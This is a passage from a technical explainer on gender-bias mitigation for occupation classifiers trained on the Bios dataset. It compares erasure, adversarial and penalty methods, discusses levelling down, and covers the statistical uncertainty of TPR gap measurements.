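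$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{x}_w,\mathbf{x}'_w)]+\mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{x}_m,\mathbf{x}'_m)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\mathbf{x}_w,\mathbf{x}_m)]$$

The function $k$ is near 1 for two similar vectors and near 0 for very different ones. The formula compares how similar vectors are within each gender with how similar they are between women and men. With LEOPARD's choice of $k$, the result is zero only if the two genders' distributions are identical.

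The engineer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more information. In the version below, LEACE first removes the linear gender information. The table shows results on Bios with a frozen BERT and a small neural network as the occupation classifier. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods that Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented. Guessing would identify gender correctly 53.5% of the time.

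| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | RMS gap (points) | Gap-share correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 79.5% | 15.6 | 0.84 |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | – | 72.7% | 10.4 | 0.27 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | – | 70.1% | 10.6 | 0.13 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 7.3 | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 6.5 | 0.09 |

Erasing gender almost completely lowered accuracy by about 25 points and still left an RMS gap of 8.2 points. Keeping 250 dimensions instead of 350 lowered accuracy by another 2.6 points and halved the gap-share correlation, but it did not narrow the gap. The remaining gaps no longer followed the gender balance of each occupation.

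INLP had a slightly smaller gap (9.5 points) and higher accuracy (75.2%) than LEOPARD with 250 dimensions, even though INLP's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different occupation classifiers and started from different gaps. But it suggests that anyone who cares about TPRs should erase gender within each occupation, whereas LEOPARD matches the distributions for all women and all men across occupations.

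Erasing gender completely limits a classifier's accuracy, whatever the method. If the vectors contain no information about gender, the classifier must give each label to the same share of women and men. With the 500 women and 500 men from before, suppose it labels half of each group as nurses. Since 400 of the women are nurses, it must mislabel at least 150 of them as surgeons. It must also mislabel at least 150 male surgeons as nurses. Its accuracy can't exceed 70%, and labeling a different share as nurses wouldn't raise that limit. Even in this best case, it identifies 62.5% of the female nurses and all of the male ones. The 28 occupations in Bios are less divided by gender overall, so the unavoidable loss is smaller, but not zero.

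*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that earlier methods also leave more gender information behind than they seem to. On Bios, after the best earlier method was applied, a strong nonlinear classifier could still predict gender 8 points better than chance from a frozen BERT and 14 points better from a fine-tuned one.

Their own method, Obliviator, got gender accuracy down to chance. It minimises a measure of dependence called HSIC, which looks for any pair of smooth functions, one of the vector and one of gender, that vary together. If no such pair exists, the vector and gender are independent. In simplified form, Obliviator trains a new encoder on top of the old one to minimise

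$$\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{z},\text{gender})-\tau\,\text{HSIC}(\mathbf{z},\text{occupation})$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the new vector and $\tau$ sets how much weight to put on keeping occupation information. It works in many small steps, and after each one it rearranges the vectors to make the occupation information easier to keep. Without occupation labels, it tries to preserve the original vector instead.

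At every level of gender erasure, Obliviator kept more occupation accuracy than the competing methods. The loss of accuracy depended on the encoder. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and occupation labels to guide the erasure, complete erasure reduced accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the real world. This can be only partly right, because although a better encoder can separate gender from occupation more cleanly, the minimum loss depends on who holds which job in the data. They also measured the effect on TPR gaps using tweets, so it is unclear how much complete erasure with Obliviator would help female surgeons on Bios.

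*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) keeps information in a different way. It first predicts a person's gender from the vector, then applies one reversible transformation if the prediction is "woman" and another if it is "man", so that both groups end up with the same distribution. Each transformation repeatedly rotates the vectors and replaces each number with a value that depends on its rank among people of the same gender. A number at the 90th percentile among women is therefore replaced with the same value as one at the 90th percentile among men.

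Because each transformation is reversible, someone who knows the person's gender can recover the original vector. Running a woman's vector forwards through the women's transformation and then backwards through the men's also gives an estimate of what it would be if she were a man. In practice, errors in the gender predictions prevent a perfect match.

Matching by rank can still mix up occupations. If we rank the 500 women and 500 men by nurse score within their own gender, the middle woman is a nurse and the middle man is a surgeon, but both get the same new value. Someone who knows their genders can recover the original scores, but an occupation classifier that sees only the new value can't tell the two apart.

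### Changing what training minimises

If an engineer can fine-tune the encoder, they can discourage it from using gender in the first place. One way is adversarial training, with a gender classifier as the adversary:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, layer}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \ L_{\text{occupation}}-\lambda L_{\text{gender}}$$

Each $L$ is a prediction error. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce $L_{\text{gender}}$ and the encoder to increase it. It also adjusts the encoder and classification layer together to reduce $L_{\text{occupation}}$. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two errors when training the encoder.

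When Jin and colleagues used this method directly on Bios, the average TPR gap fell by about 30%, a smaller proportional reduction than INLP's, but accuracy fell by less than half a point. During fine-tuning, the encoder can learn other ways to represent occupation, whereas a projection can only remove information.

Adversarial training is a less reliable way to remove gender information. Ravfogel and colleagues cite Elazar and Goldberg, who found that a newly trained classifier could often recover a protected attribute even when the adversary used in training could not. This happened because the encoder had learned to defeat only that adversary. As with balanced training data, the remaining gender information matters mainly if someone reuses the encoder.

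An ordinary adversary has the same problem as erasure over the whole dataset, because it can predict gender partly by recognising nurses. Giving the adversary each person's true occupation as an input fixes this. The encoder's output can then improve the adversary's predictions only through differences between women and men in the same occupation, so training does not push the encoder to hide the occupation itself.

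Another option is to penalise unequal results directly. A TPR is a count of correct predictions, which changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. A penalty can use the average prediction error for each gender in each occupation instead:

$$L_{\text{occupation}}+\lambda\sum_y\left(\bar{L}_{\text{women},y}-\bar{L}_{\text{men},y}\right)^2$$

Equal average errors don't guarantee equal TPRs, for the same reason that equal average scores don't. *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural Network Classifiers for Job Recommendations* (Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues, 2023) instead compares whole distributions of predictions. Its penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the women's predicted probabilities would have to shift, on average, to match the men's. The engineer can apply the penalty only to chosen occupations, such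 as those with the largest gaps. On Bios, the penalty reduced bias more than a standard alternative did.

### Mitigation without gender labels

All these methods require the gender of the people in the training data, which employers often don't have or can't legally use. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov and colleagues use first names and surnames instead, because word vectors for names reflect the gender and race that people associate with those names. They add a penalty that discourages any correlation between a person's name vector and the classifier's predicted probability for that person's true occupation. The classifier needs names only during training. On Bios, the penalty reduced both gender and race gaps with almost no loss in overall TPR.

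Orgad and Belinkov's *BLIND* (2023), which also doesn't use names, trains a second model to predict from the encoder's vector for a biography whether the occupation classifier will be right. If success is easy to predict, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, such as "she" for a nurse, so BLIND gives that biography less weight in training. This reduced gender bias on Bios, sometimes by as much as methods that use gender labels. But success can also be easy to predict because a biography clearly describes a nurse's work, and BLIND gives those biographies less weight too.

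### Editing gender features inside the model

Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that respond to gender and switch them off, instead of transforming the final vector. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on an extreme version of Bios in which all the nurses in the training data were women and all the professors were men. Because gender and occupation match perfectly in this data, the labels alone don't determine which one the classifier should learn.

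Researchers broke down the activity of a small text-generating model into thousands of simpler features and picked out those that affected the classifier's predictions. A person then judged which features were about gender, and the researchers turned those off. The classifier went from mostly predicting gender to mostly predicting occupation. After the researchers retrained its last layer, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is impressive, given that the training data contained no male nurses or female professors. But the task had only two occupations. Judging features by hand would be harder with 28 occupations, because words such as "midwife" carry information about both gender and work.

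GRADIEND, by Drechsel and Herbold (2025), edits the model's weights. It learns which weight changes make a language model more likely to predict female or male words, summarises them as a single adjustable number, and uses that number to shift the weights towards neutrality. An engineer would normally apply this before training the model to classify occupations. The model could then relearn the link between "nurse" and "she" from the biographies, since the RoBERTa model that started from random weights learned it from them.

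## Who gains and who loses when the average gap falls?

Papers on mitigation often report one accuracy figure and one RMS gap for each method. Neither number shows which people the treated classifier has started to find, or stopped finding. Suppose a treatment has this effect in one occupation:

| | Men's TPR | Women's TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| After | 65% | 64% | −1 |

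The gap has almost gone, but the classifier now misses six more of every hundred women and 15 more of every hundred men. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group, or for everyone, is called levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness methods end up doing this because they define fairness as a small gap. An engineer can shrink a gap by raising the lower rate or lowering the higher one, and lowering a rate is easier because it is always possible.

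### Is a smaller gap worth having if nobody gains?

Philosophers had this argument before anyone applied it to classifiers, and Derek Parfit (1995) named it the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be better in one way, even though it would not help the blind. Many people find that absurd, and they would say the same about the six women.

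Someone who values equality can reply that they value other things too, so they can call 65 and 64 fairer than 80 and 70 but worse overall. Parfit accepts that this is consistent, but it doesn't answer the objection that nothing about the change to 65 and 64 is good.

Another reply is that inequality matters because of how people were treated, not because unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. On this view, women may have a claim to be raised to the men's level but no claim that the men be brought down. This avoids the objection, but it doesn't support the treatment in the table. It could support a treatment that stopped the classifier from penalising the word "she", even if the new classifier found fewer people. The TPRs can't show whether this happened, because a method could equalise them by dropping some of the men it had found and still react to "she" exactly as before.

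The reply most relevant to recruitment is about limited places. *Priority and Position* (Freiman, 2014) describes Brighouse and Swift's version of it, which concerns *positional goods*, whose value depends on how much other people have. A runner's starting position is one example, because moving every runner forward by the same distance helps nobody. Interviews may also be positional. Suppose an occupation has 100 women and 100 men, and a recruiter picks ten people at random from those the classifier finds. The recruiter would expect to pick 4.7 women before the treatment (10 × 70/150) and 5.0 after it (10 × 64/129). Women would therefore get slightly more of the interviews, even though the classifier finds fewer of them.

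This works only if the number of places stays at ten. If a hospital sends a job advertisement to every surgeon the classifier finds, the only effect of the treatment is that six fewer women receive it. Freiman disputes the positional argument for goods such as education on similar grounds, because levelling down might open five jobs to the less educated while preventing six others from being created. A recruiter with a bad search tool might likewise interview fewer people, or go back to asking colleagues for names. Brighouse and Swift themselves acknowledge, in an abstract in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), that an unfair competition can leave some people better off all things considered.

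So the same pair of true positive rates can be good or bad for women, depending on what the recruiter does next. Narayanan (2025) argues more generally, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to what happens to people.

### A test of four methods

Levelling down does happen on Bios. In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) proposed two conditions for a successful method. In each occupation, the gender with the lower TPR should do no worse than before, and the gap should shrink substantially. A stricter version also requires that the other gender does no worse.

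They tested CDA, the erasure method INLP, an equal-opportunity method and decoupled classifiers, running each five times. The equal-opportunity method follows Hardt and colleagues and tries to equalise the TPRs directly. Decoupled classifiers are separate classifiers for women and men.

The last three columns give the number of occupations, out of 28. The counts for both sets of conditions come from the paper's per-occupation results.

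| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Gap widened | Both conditions met | Stricter version met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.65 | 80.6% | 78.7% | – | – | – |
| Equal opportunity | 72.8% | 11.98 | 73.4% | 71.4% | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Decoupled | 79.9% | 15.61 | 80.6% | 78.7% | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| CDA | 79.8% | 14.15 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 11 | 14 | 4 |
| INLP | 78.1% | 12.11 | 78.9% | 76.8% | 4 | 12 | 6 |

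The equal-opportunity method and INLP reduced the RMS gap by about the same amount, but the equal-opportunity method lowered TPR by about seven points for both women and men, while INLP lowered it by less than two for each. Three of the methods widened the gap in 39% of occupations, and INLP did so in 14%. No method met both conditions in more than half of the occupations. Zhu and colleagues also combined CDA with INLP, which met both conditions in 12 occupations, the same number as INLP alone.

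### Nurses, surgeons and paralegals

The equal-opportunity method had very different effects in different occupations. The gaps below are sizes only, without a sign, as in the paper.

| Occupation | Women's TPR | Men's TPR | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80.5% → 69.9% | 70.4% → 69.9% | 10.1 → 0.2 |
| Surgeon | 36.1% → 36.9% | 62.4% → 40.2% | 26.2 → 3.3 |
| Dietitian | 76.2% → 58.2% | 56.3% → 64.2% | 20.0 → 6.1 |
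| Paralegal | 35.3% → 11.7% | 6.5% → 24.2% | 28.8 → 12.5 |
| Psychologist | 65.3% → 48.4% | 62.3% → 73.7% | 3.0 → 25.3 |
| Physician | 95.2% → 93.9% | 78.5% → 70.5% | 16.8 → 23.4 |

Nurses are a clear example of levelling down. Male nurses had the lower TPR, and it did not improve, while the classifier stopped correctly identifying more than one in ten of the female nurses. Judged by the gap alone, this would look like the method's best result.

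For surgeons, nearly all of the improvement also came from finding fewer men, so whether it helped women depends on whether places are limited. With the dataset's mix of women and men, women's share of the surgeons the classifier found would rise from 9% to 14%. A recruiter who interviewed 50 of those surgeons would see about seven women instead of five. But a hospital that advertised to all of them would reach almost as many women as before, and about a third fewer surgeons in total.

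The result for dietitians is closer to redistribution, as men's TPR rose by eight points and women's fell by 18. Among paralegals, the treatment reversed the gap. Women's TPR is now 12.5 points lower than men's, but this meets the conditions for success because men started with the lower TPR and the gap shrank. Among psychologists, the gap grew from near zero to 25 points. TPR fell for both women and men in 18 of the 28 occupations.

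Hardt and colleagues designed the original method for yes-or-no decisions, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to 28 labels. The adaptation may have caused some of these reversals. Each person gets exactly one predicted occupation, so labelling more men as psychologists means labelling fewer men with other occupations, which changes the TPRs for those occupations too.

### How far to trust the study

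The classifier was logistic regression, and only INLP used input from BERT, so the results for the other three methods are weak evidence about BERT-style classifiers. Zhu and colleagues use the same "before" figures for INLP as for the other methods. If those figures come from a classifier without BERT, the INLP comparison mixes the effect of erasing gender with the effect of switching to BERT vectors.

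The researchers also removed common words from the biographies, including "he", "she", "his" and "her". CDA therefore changes little of the classifier's input, because swapping a pronoun has no effect if it is then removed. CDA lowered the RMS gap by only 1.5 points here, and it might have lowered it more on the full text.

The second condition requires a substantial fall in the gap, but the paper counts any fall. Among professors, the decoupled classifiers cut the gap from 0.20 points to 0.19. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this method did best, both before and after they weighted the occupations by size. Since professors are 30% of the dataset, much of the weighted score depends on that drop of a hundredth of a percentage point. The method's tiny effect isn't surprising, because a classifier trained only on women learns that women in Bios are often nurses and rarely surgeons, as it would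 have learned from the word "she".

The paper's text also contradicts its table on INLP. It says that INLP hurts more than a third of the groups and cites the table, which gives 14%. The individual results support the table, because the gap widened only for architects, dentists, physicians and professors. But the worse-served gender lost some TPR in 15 occupations, so "more than a third" would be an understatement if it referred to TPRs.

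For architects, INLP raised the TPR from 55.9% to 58.4% for men and from 57.8% to 64.9% for women. This counts as a failure because the gap widened from 1.9 points to 6.6, even though both groups gained.

Zhu and colleagues open with the example of a hospital whose debiased classifier shows a surgeon's job to even fewer female surgeons than before. In their own results, only counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) had this effect on female surgeons, and the drop was less than one point. They did find levelling down, but it mostly hurt other groups.

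### Newer work

Some recent papers still report too little for readers to detect levelling down. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) compares methods on Bios by accuracy and RMS gap. One of them, AdvEns, has a gap of only 6.1 points, but its accuracy is 60.2%, about 20 points below what a frozen BERT normally achieves. Predictions must have become much less accurate for some people, but readers can't tell from these two figures which people were affected.

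*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* is more informative because it reports accuracy separately for women and men. With Auto-Debias, one of the methods it tests, Llama 3.1's RMS gap fell by 0.07 points. Accuracy for women didn't change, while accuracy for men, which was already lower, fell by 0.2 points. The effect is very small, but it looks like levelling down.

Proskurina and colleagues calculate a gap for every occupation, but a gap alone doesn't show how the results changed for each gender. When the gap for attorneys almost disappeared in their few-shot version, the model could have been finding more female attorneys or fewer male ones.

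Choosing between finished models can level down too. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* weighs fairness against accuracy using $\lambda$, which it varies from zero to infinity. With enough weight on fairness, the best choice on Bios is the model with the smallest total variation distance, even though it classifies less than a third of biographies correctly.

To prevent this, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends minimum rate constraints, which require every group's results to reach an acceptable level. If the minimum TPR were 75%, the classifier with TPRs of 80% and 70% would fail, and so would the one with 65% and 64%. To pass, either classifier would have to correctly identify more women.

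*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) holds the total constant instead. In its simulations of online advertising, when advertisers competed strongly, the platform's optimal way to equalise was to show important ads to fewer people in the better-off group, with no gain for the others. Requiring the platform to show as many of these ads as before prevented this. A similar requirement for an occupation classifier would be to correctly identify at least as many surgeons as before. If the total stays the same and the gap shrinks, the worse-served gender's TPR has to rise. The equal-opportunity method would fall far short of this requirement for surgeons.

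*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) considers only models on the *Pareto front*, where no group's error can fall unless another group's rises. This rules out the classifier with 65% and 64%, because the original does better for both genders. The method did well on US employment data. Bios would be harder because it has 56 groups if each gender in each occupation counts as one. With that many groups, a model that improves results for one group and worsens them for the other 55 can still be on the front.

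### What to report for each occupation

A useful table gives both TPRs before and after treatment, the number of people in each group, and a margin of error. The example below uses INLP's results for two occupations. The group sizes assume that a quarter of the dataset's nurses and surgeons are in the test set, and the margins are 95% intervals based on those sizes.

| Group | People | TPR before | TPR after | Change in people found |
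|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 493 | 36.1% ± 4.2 | 42.6% ± 4.4 | +32 |
| Male surgeons | 2,825 | 62.4% ± 1.8 | 58.3% ± 1.8 | −116 |
| Female nurses | 4,309 | 80.5% ± 1.2 | 75.5% ± 1.3 | −216 |
| Male nurses | 434 | 70.4% ± 4.3 | 67.7% ± 4.4 | −12 |

The TPR gap between men and women shrank in both occupations, from 26.2 points to 15.6 for surgeons and from 10.1 to 7.9 for nurses. Female surgeons gained from the treatment, but male nurses did not, although they too started with a lower TPR than the other gender in their occupation.

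Evaluations need a separate rule for small groups. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), which tests a small version of BERT on Bios, keeps an occupation only if the test set has at least 200 women and 200 men in it. With 200 people, the margin of error on a TPR near 50% is about seven percentage points. That minimum would exclude rappers, so it seems better to report their figures with a very wide margin of error than to leave them out.

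TPRs also don't measure harm to people outside the occupation. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fairness methods on a system that predicts which students will succeed, using records of 42,138 students. One method closed the gender gap in TPR, but only by wrongly predicting success for many more students who went on to fail. Among women, the false positive rate rose from 56% to 84%. For surgeons, the corresponding measure would be the number of nurses and physicians whom the classifier newly labels as surgeons.

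The margins in the table above account only for random variation in who is in the test set. INLP's results also varied between the five runs. The standard deviation of the TPR for female surgeons was 9.4 points, larger than their gain of 6.5. Yet the gap for surgeons varied by only half a point, because the women's and men's TPRs rose and fell together. The evidence that INLP narrowed the gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it correctly classified more female surgeons.

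## Is a measured improvement larger than chance?

The gaps would differ if someone repeated one of these experiments with the same method. Another test set would contain other people, and some occupations have so few women or men that a handful of them can move the gap by several points. Another fine-tuning seed (the number that controls the random starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples) would produce a slightly different classifier. The encoder also has a pre-training seed, which most researchers can't vary because they download a finished model. A dataset with 28 other occupations would also give different results. An improvement means little unless it is larger than the differences these four sources of noise produce on their own.

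### The margin of error on one gap

The standard error of a measured rate is its typical distance from the rate that an unlimited number of similar biographies would give. For a TPR, it depends on the rate itself and on the number $n$ of people in the group. The squared errors of the two rates add up to the squared error of the gap:

$$\text{SE}(\text{Gap}_y)=\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{women},y}(1-\text{TPR}_{\text{women},y})}{n_{\text{women},y}}+\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}(1-\text{TPR}_{\text{men},y})}{n_{\text{men},y}}}$$

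The 2019 bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points. The table shows the uncertainty in that gap for the full Bios test set, and what it would be for a test set made up of 30% of a random sample of 10,000 biographies.

| Test set | Female surgeons | Male surgeons | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the gap |
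|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 493 | 2,825 | 2.4 | −21 to −12 |
| From 10,000 biographies | 15 | 87 | 13.7 | −43 to +10 |

The full test set leaves no real doubt that this classifier misses women more often than men. About one in nine test sets of the smaller size would show a gap in favour of women for the same classifier. Women account for almost 90% of the squared error in both rows, so adding male surgeons would barely reduce it.

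An audit with a small test set can also miss a real gap. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate how many people an audit needs in each group. As a rule of thumb, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap that is 2.8 times its standard error. For surgeons, that gap is about 7 points with the full test set and 38 points with the small one. Finding "no significant gap" with 15 women would therefore be almost no evidence that a real gap is absent.

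*L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (Jourdan, 2024) reports a surgeon gap of −17.8 points for a bag-of-words classifier and −22.3 for DistilBERT, and concludes that the simpler model is fairer. If each figure came from a separate full-size test set, the difference of 4.5 points would have a standard error of about 3.4, so it could easily be chance. If both classifiers labelled the same people, the standard error is probably smaller, because surgeons whom both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Readers can't calculate it from the two gaps alone, because it depends on how often the classifiers disagreed about the same person.

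### Two hundred classifiers

The sign of a gap can flip in small samples. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) drew 50 random samples of Bios at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. Every sample had the same proportions of women and men in each occupation as the full dataset. They fine-tuned a DistilBERT on 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%, giving 200 classifiers.

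With 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, most classifiers had a negative TPR gap for surgeons, but some had a positive one. The comparison of the spread of the gaps at different sample sizes excludes 15 of the 28 occupations because, for each of them, the classifier assigned the occupation to no women or to no men in at least one sample.

Some of the change with sample size isn't due to chance. A test set from 10,000 biographies contains about 100 surgeons, but the classifiers labelled only 41 people as surgeons, 30 of them correctly. With 120,000 biographies, the test set contains about 1,230 surgeons, and the classifiers labelled 903 people as surgeons. A classifier trained on few surgeons misses most of them, and its average gap can differ for that reason alone. Testing the same classifier on more biographies would measure its gap more precisely but wouldn't change it.

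For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend the selection-rate gap, which compares the shares of all women and all men whom the classifier labels as surgeons. It varied by about 0.01 between samples, against 0.1 for the TPR gap and 0.2 for the precision gap. (They call these figures variances, but they are about the right size for standard deviations.)

They attribute the tenfold difference to the selection rate using all 41 predicted surgeons, while the other two measures use only the 30 correct ones. But using 41 people instead of 30 would reduce the relative error by only about 15%. The main reason is that the women's selection rate divides by the roughly 1,400 women in the test set, while their TPR divides by only the 15 who are surgeons.

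The selection gap is steadier than the TPR gap, but it measures something different. Even a perfect classifier would have a selection gap of −4.3 points for surgeons on Bios, so the measure gives little indication of whether a classifier misses female surgeons. It isn't always stable enough either, since its sign changed for physicians in some of the small samples. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a measure by sample size may be inappropriate when its meaning matters. With 15 female surgeons, it is more honest to report the TPR gap with its very wide interval.

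Physicians in Bios are 49.5% women, and Jourdan et al. expected a gap against women or no gap. In the larger samples, however, all three measures showed a gap against men. This result is probably not due to chance, because Chen et al. and Zhu et al. also found a higher TPR for female physicians with different classifiers.

They also tested a form of scrubbing on the samples of 120,000. They changed every first name to "Camille" and gave every biography the pronouns and titles of one gender. The classifiers then labelled more women as surgeons and as physicians. For both occupations, the TPR gap moved in women's favour, narrowing for surgeons and widening for physicians, while the precision gap moved in men's favour. The two gaps moved in opposite directions for 14 occupations in all. More samples wouldn't resolve this conflict, because a classifier that labels more women as surgeons finds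 more of the women who are surgeons but usually also mislabels more women who aren't.

Each of the study's 50 samples contains 120,000 biographies, almost a third of Bios, so the samples share many of the same people. The significance tests treat the samples as independent, which is reasonable for conclusions about Bios but makes the results look more certain than they are for biographies in general.

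### Why noise makes the RMS gap too large

Noise makes a single gap uncertain in both directions, but it pushes a summary of the gaps upwards. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, demonstrate this for six common ways of summarising differences between groups. If the true gap is zero, a measurement of +5 points is as likely as one of −5, and the two average to zero. Their squares don't. On average,

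$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{Gap}}_y^{\,2}\big]=\text{Gap}_y^2+\text{SE}_y^2$$

where the hat marks the measured gap. Suppose a classifier has no gap in any of the 28 occupations, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The RMS gap will come out near 5 points. The average absolute gap will be about 4, and the largest gap will typically be around 11.

The smallest groups add the most noise to the RMS gap. The full test set has about 34 female rappers, so with a TPR near 50%, the gap for rappers has a standard error of 9 points. An error of that size in this one occupation would produce an RMS gap of about 1.7 points, even if the measured gaps in the other 27 were zero.

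The same classifier will tend to look more biased on a smaller test set, which affects comparisons between papers. The noise also hides part of a real improvement. If the noise is 5 points and a treatment lowers the measured RMS gap from 15 to 10, the true gap has fallen from about 14.1 to 8.7, a reduction of 39% rather than 33%.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance of a model's performance across groups by subtracting the average squared standard error. Applied to squared gaps, the same idea gives

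$$\text{RMS}_{\text{corrected}}=\sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{28}\sum_y\left(\widehat{\text{Gap}}_y^{\,2}-\widehat{\text{SE}}_y^{\,2}\right)\right)}$$

If the measured RMS gap is 7 points and each gap has a standard error of 5 points, the corrected RMS gap is √(7² − 5²) ≈ 4.9 points. The difference under the square root can be negative when the true gaps are small, so the formula replaces negative values with zero.

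The correction is right on average before the cut-off at zero and the square root, but any single result can still be far off. It also relies on good estimates of the standard errors, which are hardest to get for small groups, where they matter most. If a classifier correctly identifies none of five female rappers, the formula gives their TPR a standard error of zero, even though five people are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The correction removes only the noise from the test set, so an improvement due to a lucky fine-tuning seed would remain.

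Estimating a margin of error for the corrected figure requires a second correction. A common method, the bootstrap, draws people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. It recalculates the figure on many such sets and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. But the rates in each redrawn set vary around the measured rates, which already vary around the true ones, so each redrawn set contains about twice the original noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the original correction from each recalculated figure.

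The intervals were tested on simulated data for 100 groups of about 50 people. When all the groups had the same true performance, neither the ordinary 95% intervals nor those with one correction contained the correct value in any of 1,000 trials, while those with both corrections contained it in more than 99%. When true performance differed between the groups, the ordinary intervals contained the correct value in 10% to 15% of trials, and those with both corrections did in 93% to 95%.

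The choice of interval can change the conclusion. On a standard dataset of US incomes, the ordinary intervals indicated that a classifier's TPR clearly varied by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero for both. The smallest groups contained too few people to tell whether the classifier was fair.

### The luck of one BERT

Fine-tuning is easy to repeat, and the results can vary widely between runs. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, INLP raised the TPR for female surgeons by an average of 6.5 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4. The standard error is therefore 9.4/√5, or 4.2 points, and the gain is only about 1.5 times that. More runs would reduce this error, but not the error from the test set if every run uses the same female surgeons.

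Pre-training is much harder to repeat. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT 25 times, changing only its random starting weights and the order of its training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They froze each encoder, trained five coreference systems on top of it, and tested these on the Winogender sentences. Their bias score was the correlation, across 60 occupations, between how strongly a system linked each occupation to women and women's share of that occupation in US labour statistics.

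Bias scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pre-training run, while accuracy hardly varied. A typical encoder's score, averaged over its five coreference systems, was 0.11 from the overall mean. Sellam and colleagues calculate that this distance would have been 0.05 if only the coreference training had mattered, so pre-training accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in these averages. Two of the encoders scored 0.368 and 0.571, so replacing the second with the first would lower measured bias by 0.203 without any mitigation.

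To separate a treatment from this kind of luck, Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap. They tested it on counterfactual data augmentation, continuing the pre-training of all 25 encoders on text with randomly swapped pronouns. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw 25 pre-training seeds at random from the 25, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 60 occupations in the same way.
3. Calculate the average bias score on this selection for the untreated encoders and for their treated versions, and subtract.
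4. Repeat 1,000 times.

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the treatment fails to lower the score. Step 3 compares each encoder with its own treated version, so an encoder that started out unusually biased doesn't distort the result. The bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001. This drop is smaller than the difference between the two untreated encoders above, but it's much better evidence because it held up across 25 encoders.

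The researchers then tested whether using the swapped text from the start of pre-training would work better. Another 25 encoders pre-trained this way had a lower score again, at 0.192 against 0.256 for the shorter treatment. (The second figure differs slightly from the 0.261 in the first analysis.) These encoders had no untreated counterparts, so the procedure drew seeds for the two groups separately. The strength of the evidence depended on which sources of noise the procedure included.

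| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

Running many seeds and treating the 60 occupations as fixed would support a claim of clear improvement for those occupations in those sentences. The evidence for occupations in general is weak, although a p-value of 0.132 doesn't show that the longer treatment adds nothing.

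These results come from frozen encoders and short coreference sentences. The pre-training seed may matter less for a classifier fine-tuned on Bios, since even a RoBERTa that started from random weights learned nearly the usual pattern of gaps from the biographies. But most work on Bios uses the one BERT that Google published, which Sellam and colleagues describe as something of an outlier among their reproductions on some language tasks. Strictly speaking, those papers report a treatment's effect on that model only.

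The choice of occupations matters on Bios too. Bios has only 28 occupations, so a gap-share correlation of 0.78 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.89. Scrubbing lowered the correlation for the 2019 bag-of-words classifier from 0.85 to 0.74. If the two correlations came from different sets of occupations, a drop of that size could easily be chance. They come from the same set, which makes the comparison more precise, but calculating how much more precise would require the gap for each occupation.

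### Testing 28 occupations at once

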